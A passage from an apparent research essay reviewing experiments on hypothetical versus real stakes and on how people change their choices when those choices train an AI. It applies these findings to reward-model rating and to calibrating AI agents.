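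The stakes in that experiment were modest. The list paid investors 12 times the original amounts, but each row had only a 1 in 40 chance of being paid, because the researchers drew one of four tasks and then one of ten rows. In row 6, the risky gamble was worth €6.12 more on average, so choosing it added about 15 cents to a professional's expected winnings. The same choice added $4.59 in Holt and Laury's highest-paying sessions. The experiment is good evidence about the payments researchers normally offer, and its authors claim no more than that.

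Brañas-Garza, Estepa-Mohedano and colleagues (2021), in *To pay or not to pay*, compared payment schemes in three countries, using a shorter list of five rows. They paid a third of the participants for certain, gave a third a one-in-ten chance of payment, and told the rest that the money was imaginary. The average numbers of safe choices were as follows:

| Country | People | Paid for certain | One in ten paid | Imaginary |
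|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain (students) | 179 | 2.85 | 2.33 | 2.77 |
| Nigeria (parents) | 360 | 3.08 | 2.86 | 3.09 |
| Honduras (parents) | 360 | 2.00 | 1.94 | 2.14 |

Paid and hypothetical choices were similar in all three countries. Brañas-Garza and colleagues also ruled out a gap as large as the one Holt and Laury had found, which was one safe choice. Their test for this is more lenient than it sounds because the short list keeps only the rows with chances of 10, 40, 50, 60 and 90 percent. People who would have made six, seven or eight safe choices on the full list all make four on the short one, and much of the shift that Holt and Laury saw for large amounts happened in that range. The stakes were also small, with participants in Nigeria earning about 33 US cents on average.

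The Spanish students took more risk when only one in ten of them would be paid, possibly because they treated the draw and the gamble as one combined lottery. *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar pattern for choices between money now and money later. In experiments in Spain, in Nigeria and online, participants made mostly the same choices whether the payments were real or hypothetical, but paying one participant in ten was not a good substitute for paying everyone. A developer with a limited budget shouldn't assume that a small chance of payment gives results somewhere between those of full payment and no payment.

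For large decisions, a small real payment may be a worse guide than a large imaginary one. Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024), in *How Real is Hypothetical?*, studied a famous pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | X for certain | 89% chance of X, 10% chance of five times X, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of X | 10% chance of five times X |

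Standard theory says that a person should pick A both times or B both times, because the two choices differ only in an 89 percent chance of X that A and B share in the first choice and both lack in the second. Many people nevertheless pick A in the first choice, where it pays X for certain, and B in the second, where it offers a chance of a larger prize. Gneezy and colleagues put these choices to students in Nairobi, with X at either 100 or 10,000 Kenyan shillings. When X was 10,000 shillings, students could win about $400, four or five months' income for a typical participant. The larger stakes led to more departures from the theory. Choices about real large amounts were also closer to choices about imaginary large amounts than to choices about real small amounts.

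Holt and Laury's 2005 data are less favorable to imaginary stakes. Their students made 5.7 safe choices on average with both large imaginary payoffs and small real ones, one fewer than the 6.7 they made with large real payoffs. Small real payoffs did not predict choices with large real payoffs better than large imaginary ones did in either study. A developer calibrating an agent to manage someone's savings gains little by paying out gambles worth a few dollars, and can't afford to pay out gambles the size of the savings.

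### Prices and purchases

When researchers ask people what they would pay for something, the answers are usually too high. *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (Fitzgerald, 2026) cites meta-analyses of surveys about public goods in which people overstated what they would really pay by 35 to 200 percent. The lower figure is the median from a 2005 meta-analysis by Murphy and colleagues, in which some individual gaps were far larger. Fitzgerald also cites a review of 35 studies of willingness to pay. Only two reported a gap of zero, though fewer than half reported a statistically significant one.

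The meta-analyses also disagree about how much people overstate what they would pay. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, report that the estimated ratio of stated to actual payments ranges from 1.2 to 3.13, so someone who says they would pay $10 might really pay anything from $3.19 to $8.33. The gap also varies between people. In one study of a public good, it was three times as large for men as for women, so dividing everyone's answer by the same number would leave some too high and others too low.

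Haghani and colleagues concentrate on choice experiments, which resemble the comparisons that train reward models. People choose between options that differ in several features, and researchers infer how much each feature matters from the choices. The review covers 57 comparisons of imaginary choices with real or more realistic ones, and the results depend heavily on the subject:

| Field | Studies | Main result |
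|---|---|---|
| Environment | 15 | Mixed |
| Consumer goods | 18 | Strong evidence of bias in 11 |
| Health | 10 | Little or no bias in 7 |
| Transport | 14 | Significant bias in all but 2 |

Environmental and consumer researchers mostly compare hypothetical choices with choices that have real consequences in an experiment, while health researchers nearly always compare them with what patients or doctors did in practice. Some of the difference in results between fields may therefore come from the methods rather than the subject.

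In an experiment with steak, shoppers making imaginary choices overstated how likely they were to buy a steak at all, but not how much more they would pay for a better one. For example, they might say they would pay $12 for a good steak and $9 for an ordinary one when they would really pay $8 and $5. Both prices are $4 too high, but the $3 difference between them is accurate. This finding seems more relevant to AI feedback than any of the totals above. An experiment with salmon showed the same pattern. In an experiment on donations, three times as many people agreed to give when the money was imaginary.

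Sometimes hypothetical choices make people understate a value instead. In a laboratory experiment on unexpected waiting, people valued their time only 70 percent as much when the wait was hypothetical as when they had to sit through it. Several studies of drivers found a similar pattern. In another experiment, people paid more to avoid eating something unpleasant when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical. Psychologists attribute this to a "hot-cold empathy gap", in which people who are calm underestimate how strongly they will react when the moment comes. The same explanation would also fit Holt and Laury's subjects, who seem not to have foreseen how much they would dislike the prospect of leaving with $9.

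Consequences can also change which features people care about. In an experiment with food, information about taste influenced people more when they had to buy and eat the product, while information about health risks influenced them more when the choice was hypothetical. This shift is harder to correct than an inflated price because it changes how people rank the options.

The review's example closest to software is a music streaming service. Researchers ran one choice experiment with real consequences and one without. Five months after the launch, they checked what the same people had done. The experiment with real consequences predicted their behavior better, but it could work only because the researchers had something to give participants afterwards.

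### More effort without better answers

Economists also pay subjects to make them think harder. If careless raters produce noisy data, payment should reduce the noise, and older studies mostly support this. Fitzgerald cites a survey of 31 studies in which results were closer to theoretical predictions in nearly all cases when the stakes were real. But he notes that researchers measured noise in different ways and rarely tested whether the change was statistically significant. In the online experiment with investors and students, payment had no significant effect on how widely people's choices varied.

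Enke and colleagues (2023) tested how much very high stakes improve reasoning. In the same Nairobi laboratory, they offered students more than a month's income for correct answers to problems that people often get wrong. In some of these problems, people tend to ignore how common something is when judging how likely it is. In others, they tend to let an irrelevant number influence their estimate. According to Gneezy and colleagues, students spent 40 percent longer on the problems when the stakes were very high, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all. The largest improvements came from relying less on a first intuition.

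More time helps only people who know how to solve the problem. Someone who has never learned that a rare disease remains unlikely after one positive test can think for an hour and still get the answer wrong. The same is true of a chatbot rater who can't follow a proof. Payment may do more when raters can check something, such as whether a cited court case exists. Brañas-Garza and colleagues cite a review of 74 experiments in which payment seemed to affect recall, clerical work and judgements of probability, but not choices between gambles. Enke and colleagues' results suggest that even very large payments have little effect on some judgements of probability.

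Payment can also make answers worse. *Experimental methods*, a critical review of the use of money in economics experiments, argues that small payments can undermine people's own motivation to do a task well and that very large ones can make them perform worse under pressure. A volunteer who rates chatbot answers out of interest might take less care if a developer started paying two cents per rating. Whether this happens with chatbot feedback is an open question, but the possibility is a reason to test a small payment on some raters before offering it to all.

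### Moral choices and fairness

People may want to look good when they answer a moral question, and they give up nothing by doing so when the choice is hypothetical. In one of the experiments that Haghani and colleagues review, people overstated what they would pay when the money went to a wildlife campaign, but not when they were buying a voucher for themselves. In another, participants could keep money or give it up to spare another person an electric shock. They kept more of the money, and let the other person suffer more, when the money and the shocks were real.

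Another study cited in the same review found the opposite. People who had the chance to cheat on a math task cheated less than a separate group predicted they themselves would in that situation. A follow-up to the shock experiment suggests what may partly explain the gap between hypothetical and real choices. When the researchers described the imaginary situation in more detail, people's answers moved closer to what others did in the real one. Short descriptions leave out much of what influences people in the moment, perhaps the money at stake or the discomfort of doing something dishonest.

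Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) staged a real version of a standard moral dilemma. Participants could let five mice receive an electric shock or press a button to send the shock to a single mouse instead. The shock was fake, but participants didn't know that. People who only imagined the situation were about twice as likely to choose not to press the button as people who faced it. Participants also answered a set of imaginary dilemmas. Their answers didn't predict who would press the button, but did predict some aspects of how people experienced the decision.

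The second finding is more serious for calibration. A developer could correct hypothetical answers that were all off by the same amount, but these answers didn't even predict which people were more likely to act. However, this evidence comes from only one dilemma about mice, and a developer may want the AI to follow the calm answer rather than the behavior, as with the traveler who loses their nerve.

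How fairly people divide money seems to depend less on whether the money is real, at least when the sums are tiny. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2024), in *Paying £1 or nothing in dictator games*, asked 1,195 people online to split £1 with a stranger. Some split real money, some had a one-in-ten chance of payment, and the rest split imaginary money. Average giving didn't differ significantly between the groups, but the imaginary splits varied less from person to person. A developer who compared only the averages would conclude that stakes don't matter, but using the imaginary splits to fit a system to individual users would underestimate how much those users differ. The lower variation also goes against the usual expectation that answers without stakes are noisier.

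*Fairness Preferences, Actual and Hypothetical* (Peng, Naecker and colleagues, 2020), a study design from Google researchers, comes closer to AI work because it concerns the people who label data. It proposes having 1,000 online workers transcribe handwriting and then vote on a rule for sharing a bonus. Half would vote hypothetically, while the other half would know that one of their votes, drawn at random, would decide the bonus. Half of each group would also see how each rule would affect the workers' pay. The paper reports no results.

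The real vote in this plan may give workers little incentive. If the deciding vote is drawn from all 500 workers with a real vote, each has a 1 in 500 chance of deciding the outcome. A worker who would earn $2 more under one rule than another then has an expected gain of 0.4 cents from voting for it. Finding no difference between the groups might therefore mean only that the real vote was barely more consequential than the hypothetical one. A separate draw for every ten workers would have been an easy fix, raising the expected gain to 20 cents.

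Peng and colleagues also planned to use the hypothetical votes to predict the real ones. They would learn the relationship between the two among workers who hadn't seen the effects on pay, then test it on workers who had. A developer could similarly collect a small number of choices with real consequences and use them to correct a large number of hypothetical ones. The correction would fail wherever the relationship changes, as it seems to between stakes of a few dollars and a few hundred.

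### From steaks and gambles to chatbot answers

None of these experiments asked people to compare chatbot answers, but the steak result gives some reason for optimism about such comparisons. A rater who compares two answers is deciding which is better, not whether to have one at all. If the lack of stakes raises the perceived value of both answers equally, the increase cancels out in the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the difference between their scores. It does not cancel out when raters are asked questions such as "Would you use this assistant?" or put prices on answers without having to pay them.

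The change doesn't cancel out if stakes affect one answer more than the other, which is Fitzgerald's main point about experiments in general. Suppose raters value a chatbot answer without sources at $4.50 and one with sources at $5.50 when the payment is imaginary. When they have to pay, they value both at $5, because they never open the links. The average is $5 in both cases, so the usual test would find no hypothetical bias, yet a reward model trained on the imaginary choices would learn to favor answers with sources that nobody uses.

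Fitzgerald reanalyzed three experiments that varied both the stakes and some other feature. The effect of stakes on the average answer often poorly predicted how stakes changed the other feature's effect, and sometimes the two changes went in opposite directions. Most of the reassuring studies of risk and fairness measured only averages, so they are weak evidence about whether stakes would change which chatbot answer people prefer. Gandhi (2023) reports a related problem from 20 preregistered experiments with 16,071 people. Answers to imaginary scenarios exaggerated how people had behaved in five real-world trials of "nudges", which are small changes meant to influence behavior, and gave unreliable estimates of how well the nudges worked. Making the scenarios more detailed or more specific didn't consistently help.

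In the other experiments, people underestimated how much waiting would bother them until they had to wait, and they gave more weight to health warnings when they wouldn't be eating the food. By analogy, a rater who doesn't need an answer may be too patient with a long one and too impressed by its warnings. A user in a hurry might prefer two sentences. This is a guess, but a developer could test it by having some raters compare answers to questions they need answered that day.

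The gap between hypothetical and real choices may also be smaller for AI feedback than in some of these studies, for two reasons. A single chatbot answer is usually worth little, so the stakes in most comparisons are closer to splitting £1 than to gambling for $346.50. Participants who made hypothetical choices also knew their choices would have no effect, whereas a rater's choice helps to train a model. The first reason doesn't apply to advice about surgery or a pension, where the user may have a great deal to lose and the rater has nothing.

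A small study could easily miss a difference between hypothetical and real choices. Suppose raters prefer the longer answer 60 percent of the time without stakes, and a developer wants to know whether this falls to 55 percent when they receive only the answer they choose. An 80 percent chance of detecting that change at the 5 percent significance level would require about 1,530 independent comparisons in each group, and more if each rater makes several. With 100 in each group, the change would have to be about 19 percentage points to be detected as reliably.

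## Experiments in which people's choices train an AI that affects others

When people's choices train an AI, those choices may later affect strangers. Two teams have used simple games about dividing money to study how this changes what people choose. Economists in Frankfurt and Lyon told every player that an AI would learn from their choices, and varied how much influence each player had over it. Players with full influence were more generous than players who shared it. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis told only some players about the AI, and those players rejected unfair offers more often than the others did.

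### Training an AI alone or with others

*Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) reports an online experiment with students from Frankfurt, many of them studying economics. Each student first did five tedious searches through blocks of zeros and ones, so that both members of a pair would feel they had earned the money. One member, the dictator, then made 30 choices between two ways of dividing the money. Option X never gave the dictator less than option Y, and in many of the choices Y was better for the other student, the receiver. For example, X might give the dictator €8 and the receiver €2, while Y gave them €6 each.

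The researchers paid out one of the 30 choices, drawn at random. They also used the choices to train a random forest, an algorithm that builds many simple decision rules and combines their predictions. The algorithm then made a 31st choice, which accounted for half of each student's total pay. Every student knew this from the start. Students earned €14.25 on average for about 45 minutes.

Some dictators were the only source of training data for the algorithm that decided their own pair's 31st payment. Others provided 1 percent of the data, with the rest coming from 99 earlier dictators. A third group shared the training equally with one earlier dictator, whose pair also received half of what the algorithm's choice paid. The remaining dictators were the sole trainers of an algorithm that chose for a different pair, while a stranger's choices trained the one that chose for them. The dictators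 picked the selfish option this often:

| Dictator's role in training | Dictators | Selfish choices, all games | Selfish choices, games with a conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole trainer, own pair | 34 | 70.3% | 66.0% |
| One of 100 trainers | 29 | 79.2% | 80.3% |
| One of two trainers | 34 | 77.3% | 80.1% |
| Sole trainer, another pair | 30 | 70.9% | 68.5% |

When the two students' interests conflicted, dictators who shared the training chose selfishly about 14 percentage points more often than those who trained their own pair's algorithm alone. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain because the groups were small. For dictators with 99 co-trainers, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 3 to 26 points. The differences became less statistically significant when Klockmann and colleagues controlled for age, gender and field of study.

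A gap of 14 percentage points would affect a reward model. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a selfish option that wins 66 percent of comparisons gets a reward 0.66 higher than the generous option's, and one that wins 80 percent gets a reward about 1.4 higher. The gap may have less effect on an algorithm that predicts the most common choice, since the selfish option has a majority either way. Such an algorithm changes its decision only in games where the generous option loses its majority. The published version of the study, *Artificial intelligence, distributional fairness, and pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2025), nevertheless concludes that shared responsibility led to algorithms that favored selfish decisions.

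### Responsibility or money

Dictators who train the algorithm with others have less influence over their own later pay, so they might take more money now to make up for it. They might also feel less responsible, because someone who provides 1 percent of the data can tell themselves that the algorithm would have made the same choice without them.

The dictators who trained an algorithm for another pair make it possible to separate these explanations. Like the dictators with 99 co-trainers, they had practically no influence over their own 31st payment, but they alone determined what the algorithm learned about dividing two strangers' money. If losing influence over their own pay made people selfish, both groups should have been equally selfish. Dictators who were sole trainers behaved much alike whether they trained the algorithm for their own pair or another, although Klockmann and colleagues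 had predicted that training for another pair would make them more selfish. The researchers concluded that responsibility mattered more than money.

Their conclusion relies on the small gap between 66.0 and 68.5 percent, but with about 30 dictators in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 10 points in one direction to 15 in the other. That range includes an effect of money as large as the whole effect of sharing. Comparing the sole trainers for another pair with the dictators who had 99 co-trainers is more informative, because neither group could do much about their own later pay. The sole trainers chose selfishly 12 points less often, a gap about twice its standard error. This supports the explanation based on responsibility, though a larger experiment could easily revise the figure.

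Klockmann and colleagues also estimated how much weight dictators put on the receiver's money. They assumed that a dictator tries to maximize

$$U = (1 - w)\,\pi_D + w\,\pi_R$$

where the two π terms are the dictator's and the receiver's money. The weight w can take one value when the dictator has less than the receiver and another when the dictator has more. A dictator with a weight of zero cares only about their own money, and one with a negative weight would pay to make the receiver poorer. A dictator who has more than the receiver, and would still have more afterwards, gives up €1 if the receiver gains more than (1 − w)/w euros. The last column of this table gives that amount:

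| Dictator's role in training | Weight when behind | Weight when ahead | Gain needed to give up €1 when ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole trainer, own pair | 0.082 | 0.394 | €1.54 |
| One of 100 trainers | −0.050 | 0.253 | €2.95 |
| One of two trainers | −0.047 | 0.246 | €3.07 |
| Sole trainer, another pair | 0.054 | 0.382 | €1.62 |

An AI that used these estimates to divide money would give up €1 of the dictator's money to get the receiver €2 if one dictator had trained it, but not if a hundred had.

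Sharing influence over the AI's training with one person had about the same effect as sharing it with 99. If people thought about influence as in the earlier calculation, where a rater's gain from moving an average shrinks in proportion to 1/n, a dictator with half the influence would behave much more like a sole trainer than like one of a hundred. Instead, people may stop feeling fully responsible as soon as somebody else is involved. If the same is true of AI feedback, expanding from 100 raters to 10,000 would do little further harm. But the evidence on sharing with one person comes from only 34 dictators. Klockmann and colleagues had planned on 60 and collected data from 61, but analyzed only those who took part in the same period as the other groups.

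The researchers also asked most dictators to guess what an algorithm trained by others would choose in three new games. Among dictators who alone trained the algorithm for another pair, each additional selfish guess was associated with a 13.5-point higher rate of selfish choices. The figure was 7.6 points for dictators with one co-trainer and 5.3 points, not statistically significant, for those with 99. Klockmann and colleagues suggest that people without influence can excuse their own selfishness without believing that others are selfish. This is speculative, because the difference between 13.5 and 5.3 is itself not significant at the usual 5 percent level. The dictators also made their guesses after choosing, so selfish ones may have assumed that others were like them.

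### Telling people that their choices affect others later

The team's companion study, *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022), gives little support to the idea that telling raters how many people an AI will affect makes them more considerate. Dictators who learned that their choices would also train an algorithm to divide money for a future pair behaved like dictators whose choices affected only their own pair. Giving the current pair a later payment worth half of what the future pair received made no difference either, as long as the dictator's payment depended on the future dictator's share.

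Dictators became more generous when they didn't know which side they would be on. In this version, there was a 50 percent chance that the researchers would swap the later payments, so the dictator would receive half of the future receiver's share. Dictators then more often chose the option with the larger total, even at their own expense, and more often chose the one that reduced inequality.

Self-interest explains part of this. Suppose again that X pays €8 and €2 and Y pays €6 each. With the swap, the dictator's later payment averages €2.50 if the algorithm picks X and €3 if it picks Y. But choosing Y to train the algorithm to pick Y gives up €2 whenever the researchers pay out that choice, so a selfish dictator would probably still choose X. Klockmann and colleagues found that dictators became more generous than their financial incentives could explain. They suggest that uncertainty about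 their own position made people consider the division from both positions.

Both studies use the same baseline group, the 34 dictators who trained an algorithm only for their own pair. If those students happened to be unusually generous, the comparisons with them in both studies would be biased. This is less likely because the 30 participants who were the only trainers of an algorithm for another pair behaved similarly.

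### Turning down money to teach an AI

The St. Louis experiments use the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a split of a sum of money and a second player accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People often reject offers of less than about 30 percent, even though accepting would leave them with more money.

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), people recruited on Prolific accepted or rejected 24 proposals for splitting $10, which offered them between $1 and $6. Half the proposals came from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told 110 participants that their responses would train an AI, which they would meet in a later session. They didn't mention training to a control group of 103. The participants who knew about the training rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the control group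 did, by roughly a third of a standard deviation. The two groups accepted offers of $4 to $6 about equally often.

Participants could have rejected offers out of self-interest, to earn more later. The researchers drew one round at random and paid participants 5 percent of what they had earned in it, but promised to pay 15 percent in the later session. Turning down $3 therefore cost a participant 15 cents if that round was drawn. If the AI learned to offer $5 instead of $3, the participant would earn 30 cents more in a later round that counted.

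A second experiment tested this by telling 107 people that only others would meet the AI they trained. Another 127 expected to meet it themselves, and a control group of 101 heard nothing about training. Both groups of trainers rejected unfair offers more often than the control group, by roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation, and did not differ significantly from each other. They also accepted somewhat fewer fair offers, mainly because they were less willing to take $4. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people will give up money to make an AI treat others fairly.

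A participant who rejected every unfair offer gave up only about 5 cents on average over the whole experiment, assuming every amount from $1 to $6 came up equally often. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might be less willing to teach the AI to be fair if it cost more, since earlier studies found that people accept more unfair offers when the stakes are high. They also suggest that people may have trained a fair AI for others in the hope that others would do the same for them.

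The reminders about the training could also have affected the results. In every round, trainers saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI", while the control group saw neither. Some trainers may have rejected unfair offers because they felt watched rather than because they wanted to teach the AI. A control group that saw the webcam picture but knew its answers would not train an AI would help separate these motives.

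Participants also had to guess what the AI would learn. An AI designed to keep as much money as possible would learn from rejections that low offers are unprofitable. An AI designed to learn what people consider fair might also learn to avoid low offers, because rejections suggest that people find them unfair. The researchers didn't say which kind they meant, and they expect people to behave differently if told. People who rate chatbot answers usually also have to guess what the AI will learn from their ratings.

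### A habit that outlasts the training

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports the same basic result in five studies, each with about 200 to 300 participants. The change continued after the training ended. When the researchers invited participants back to play again and told them that nobody would use their responses to train an AI, those who had trained one earlier still behaved differently from those who hadn't. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit. People may also have wanted to be consistent, since someone who has rejected $2 on principle might find it awkward to accept $2 the next time.

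Either way, the result complicates any attempt to correct the data. A developer might try to measure how much the training changed people's answers by asking the same raters to answer normally afterwards. If the new behavior persists, the two sets of answers will look alike, and the developer will wrongly conclude that training changed nothing. It would be safer to collect the ordinary answers first, or from different people.

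People may reject unfair offers without meaning to teach the AI. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool points out that the researchers hadn't asked participants about their motives. He suggests that knowing about the AI might simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, and that participants "could just be taking the easy way out."

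*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three later experiments that can distinguish strategic choices from instinctive ones. Participants trained an AI that would respond to proposals in a later session, and some would make proposals to it themselves. If one of them accepted $2, they got the money and also taught the AI to accept $2, so they could later offer it $2 and keep $8. A calculating participant should therefore accept unfair offers, but participants rejected them anyway. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people rely more on intuition than on calculation when they train an AI.

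Some outside evidence supports this. *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* reports that people who did better on a test of resisting tempting but wrong answers also accepted more unfair offers. But *Is fairness intuitive?* (Merkel and Lohse, 2018) describes the evidence on whether people are fair by instinct as conflicting. A person can also decide after careful thought that an AI shouldn't accept insulting offers, whatever this costs them. The 2025 experiments are good evidence against the idea that people teach an AI whatever earns them the most money, but weaker evidence that people don't think about what they are teaching.

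### How the two sets of results fit together

The two teams made different comparisons, though both seem to find that people behave more fairly when an AI learns from them. Treiman and colleagues compared people who knew about the training with people who didn't, and never specified how much influence each person had. In Klockmann and colleagues' Frankfurt experiment, everyone knew about the training and only the amount of influence varied. Because that experiment included no dictators whose choices didn't train an AI, its results don't show whether sole trainers were unusually generous or dictators with co-trainers were unusually selfish.

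The sole trainers may have been the unusual group. They put a positive weight on the receiver's money even when the receiver already had more than they did, which Klockmann and colleagues note is not what researchers usually find. Dictators with 99 co-trainers put a slightly negative weight on it in the same situation, so their behavior may be closer to what people do when no AI is involved.

That suggests that people who feel responsible for an AI make the choices they think it ought to make, but choose as they normally would when many others share the training. This would explain both sets of results. To test it, researchers could add to the Frankfurt experiment a group of dictators whose choices don't train an AI. They could also tell some of the St. Louis trainers that they provide all of the AI's data and others that they provide 1 percent. If the explanation is right, the trainers told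 1 percent should accept about as many unfair offers as the control group.

In the experiments on hypothetical bias, making a choice real usually brought it closer to what people do in everyday life. In the training experiments, all the groups already played for real money, and the added consequence of training an AI appears to have moved some people's choices away from their everyday behavior. An algorithm can't easily detect this shift. If someone who normally accepts $3 rejects it to influence what the AI learns, the data will look as if that person would rather have nothing than $3.

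The same thing could happen when people rate chatbot answers. A rater who is tired of disclaimers might choose the less accurate of two answers because it has none, hoping that the next model will use fewer. The reward model would then learn to give less weight to accuracy. Raters could do this out of a vague wish to send a message, whereas the strategic exaggeration discussed earlier requires them to work out how the developer combines the ratings.

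People do not always teach an AI to be fair. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter, and users deliberately taught it to post racist and sexist messages. Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. The participants in St. Louis mostly agreed about what a fair split looks like, so their teaching pushed the AI in the same direction. On questions where people disagree, those who most want to change the AI could have the largest effect on it.

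### Which choices a developer should want

The right data depend on whether a developer wants the AI to learn personal preferences, factual judgements or impartial views. An online seller who wants to predict which offers customers will accept needs data on their everyday behavior. If customers reject $3 offers only while they are training the system, it will underestimate how often they normally accept them. The choices people make when they feel responsible seem more suitable for an AI that divides money, work or medical appointments among other people, because few of us would want it to copy what people do when they can blame someone else.

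A personal assistant that negotiates for its user is harder to classify. Suppose the user would accept a discount of $20 in person but teaches the assistant to hold out for $50. The user might regret this whenever the seller refuses and the user gets nothing. But if sellers learn that the assistant never takes $20, they may start offering more, which would benefit the user. The developer can't tell from the choices alone which of these outcomes the user intended, so it would do better to ask.

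The most reliable way to record everyday behavior is to avoid telling people that an AI is learning from them, as with the control group in St. Louis, but users may reasonably object to this. Researchers could instead ask people for permission to use choices they have already made. People can't have made those choices to teach the AI, although those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

The Frankfurt results suggest that a developer who wants responsible choices needs to do more than tell people that their answers will affect others. The dictators who heard that their choices would affect a future pair did not become more generous. Klockmann and colleagues recommend reminding people that every decision matters even when a company combines it with many others, but they didn't test such reminders. It would also be misleading to tell one of 10,000 raters that their answer will have a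 noticeable effect.

Developers may be able to make raters feel more responsible by describing the same influence differently. Under the conditions in Wojtowicz and colleagues' proof, training on pooled comparisons has the same average effect as following one random rater per request. A developer with 100 raters could tell each of them either "you provide 1 percent of the data" or "about one request in a hundred will follow your choices alone". The second description gives the rater sole responsibility for somebody's answer. It might lead to more considerate choices, as training the AI alone did in the Frankfurt experiment, but only an experiment could show whether it does. The developer should use this description only if the model really works that way.

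Another option is to make raters unsure which side they will be on. For example, they could judge how an AI should settle disputes between landlords and tenants before they know which role they will have. In the companion study, dictators stood to lose real money if the positions changed, so simply imagining another role might have less effect.

Developers could also ask people for a rule instead of inferring one from their choices. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, participants in a tree-harvesting game chose whether an AI assistant should help the worst-off player first or maximize the group's total harvest. What the AI will learn is obvious when people choose a principle, but not when they make 30 choices between sums of money. Klockmann and colleagues likewise favor giving AI systems explicit ethical guidelines over adding up people's choices,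 though they accept that people would have to agree on the guidelines.

### From dividing money to rating answers

In both games, people had to give up some money to be fair. A chatbot rater usually earns the same whichever answer they choose, so feeling less responsible gives them no reason to choose selfishly, but it might make them lazier. Skipping a long answer saves the rater a few minutes and harms future users, much as option X benefited the dictator and harmed the receiver. If sharing responsibility reduces effort as it reduced generosity, raters would read less carefully once they knew that thousands of others were rating too. Neither team measured effort, so this is a guess.

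The algorithms were also much simpler than a chatbot. The random forest used ten decision rules, and its only inputs were the payments, their sums and their differences. Participants could see roughly how a generous choice would lead to a generous prediction. A rater who prefers one poem to another has much less idea what a language model will learn from that preference, which could weaken the rater's feeling of responsibility and therefore the wish to teach.

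The evidence that knowing about the training changes how people respond to unfair offers is stronger than the evidence for an effect of sharing influence. Treiman and colleagues found the first effect in several experiments with hundreds of people each, though most of those people were playing for a few cents and all the experiments came from one team. The evidence for the second effect comes from a single set of groups with about 30 dictators each. It is consistent with older research outside AI by Falk, Neuber and Szech, cited by Klockmann and colleagues, in which people behaved less morally when they could tell themselves that their actions made no difference. Those older results make a real effect of shared responsibility more plausible, but they don't show how large it would be among paid raters or chatbot users.

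## Experiments in which people's choices guide an AI that acts for them

In the Frankfurt and St. Louis games, being fair cost players money. People face no such conflict when they train an AI that acts only for them, and if they misreport their preferences, they get an agent that pursues the wrong thing. A developer can therefore give people a stake in how they answer calibration questions, without carrying out any of the answers, by letting the agent make a real decision for the person who answered.

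### Thirteen gambles and a written prompt

Ellis and Huang tested this arrangement online in early 2026 with adults in the United States. Each subject first chose between two gambles 13 times, then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them. Subjects could look back at their choices while writing and had to spend at least 60 seconds on the page, so they gained little by rushing. The researchers set up two agents for each subject, both running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One received only the 13 choices and the other received only the prompt. Subjects picked one agent to decide for them, then made 13 new choices themselves.

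Each subject received $5 plus a bonus. To set the bonus, the researchers drew one of four sets of decisions about the new gambles, then drew one decision from that set, and paid the subject whatever the chosen gamble produced. The four sets were one from each of the two agents, another from the agent the subject had picked, and the subject's own choices.

The first 13 choices and the prompt each guided an agent that had a one-in-four chance of determining the bonus, or one in two if the subject picked it. A subject who preferred safe gambles but chose risky ones would teach the agent to take risks with their bonus, and one who wrote a vague prompt would give the agent little information about their preferences.

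This is a weaker guarantee than random-choice payment gives, because honesty is best only if the agent draws the right conclusions from a subject's choices. A very cautious subject who expects the agent to lean toward what most people choose might do better by exaggerating their caution. But subjects couldn't see how the agents reasoned, so they would have had trouble knowing how much to exaggerate.

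The money at stake was also small. An agent with no information about a subject correctly predicted 65 percent of the new choices, compared with 74 percent for an agent given all 13 earlier ones. If random answers are as uninformative as no answers, and getting the preferred gamble is worth $1 more to the subject, answering all 13 questions carelessly costs the subject 0.25 × 0.09 × $1, or about 2 cents. Random answers could also mislead the agent and cost more, and subjects didn't know these figures. They may have taken care mainly because they knew they were instructing an agent.

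Ellis and Huang didn't tell subjects that their new choices would serve as a benchmark for the agents. Subjects who knew might have followed their own prompts or repeated their earlier pattern to make the agents look accurate, and their choices would then not have shown what they preferred. Each new choice had a 1 in 52 chance of determining the bonus, which gave subjects an incentive to choose what they preferred.

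### What the agents learned

Of the 296 people who finished, the researchers excluded six whose prompts were useless and 23 who had pasted text into them. For the remaining 267, the agents' accuracy depended on what they knew:

| What the agent knew | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the subject | 65% |
| Two choices on easy questions | 68% |
| The subject's prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the subject's 13 choices | 73% |
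| All 13 choices | 74% |

Choices therefore raised the agent's accuracy by nine percentage points over having no information, and prompts raised it by six. A standard economic model of risk aversion, fitted to the same 13 choices, reached 75 percent accuracy, so the language model used the choices about as well as the usual method.

Two choices were enough to match the prompt if they came from the harder questions or from those based on Allais's paradox. Easy questions were less informative, presumably because most people answer them the same way. A developer could therefore learn a fair amount from a few well-chosen questions on a setup screen.

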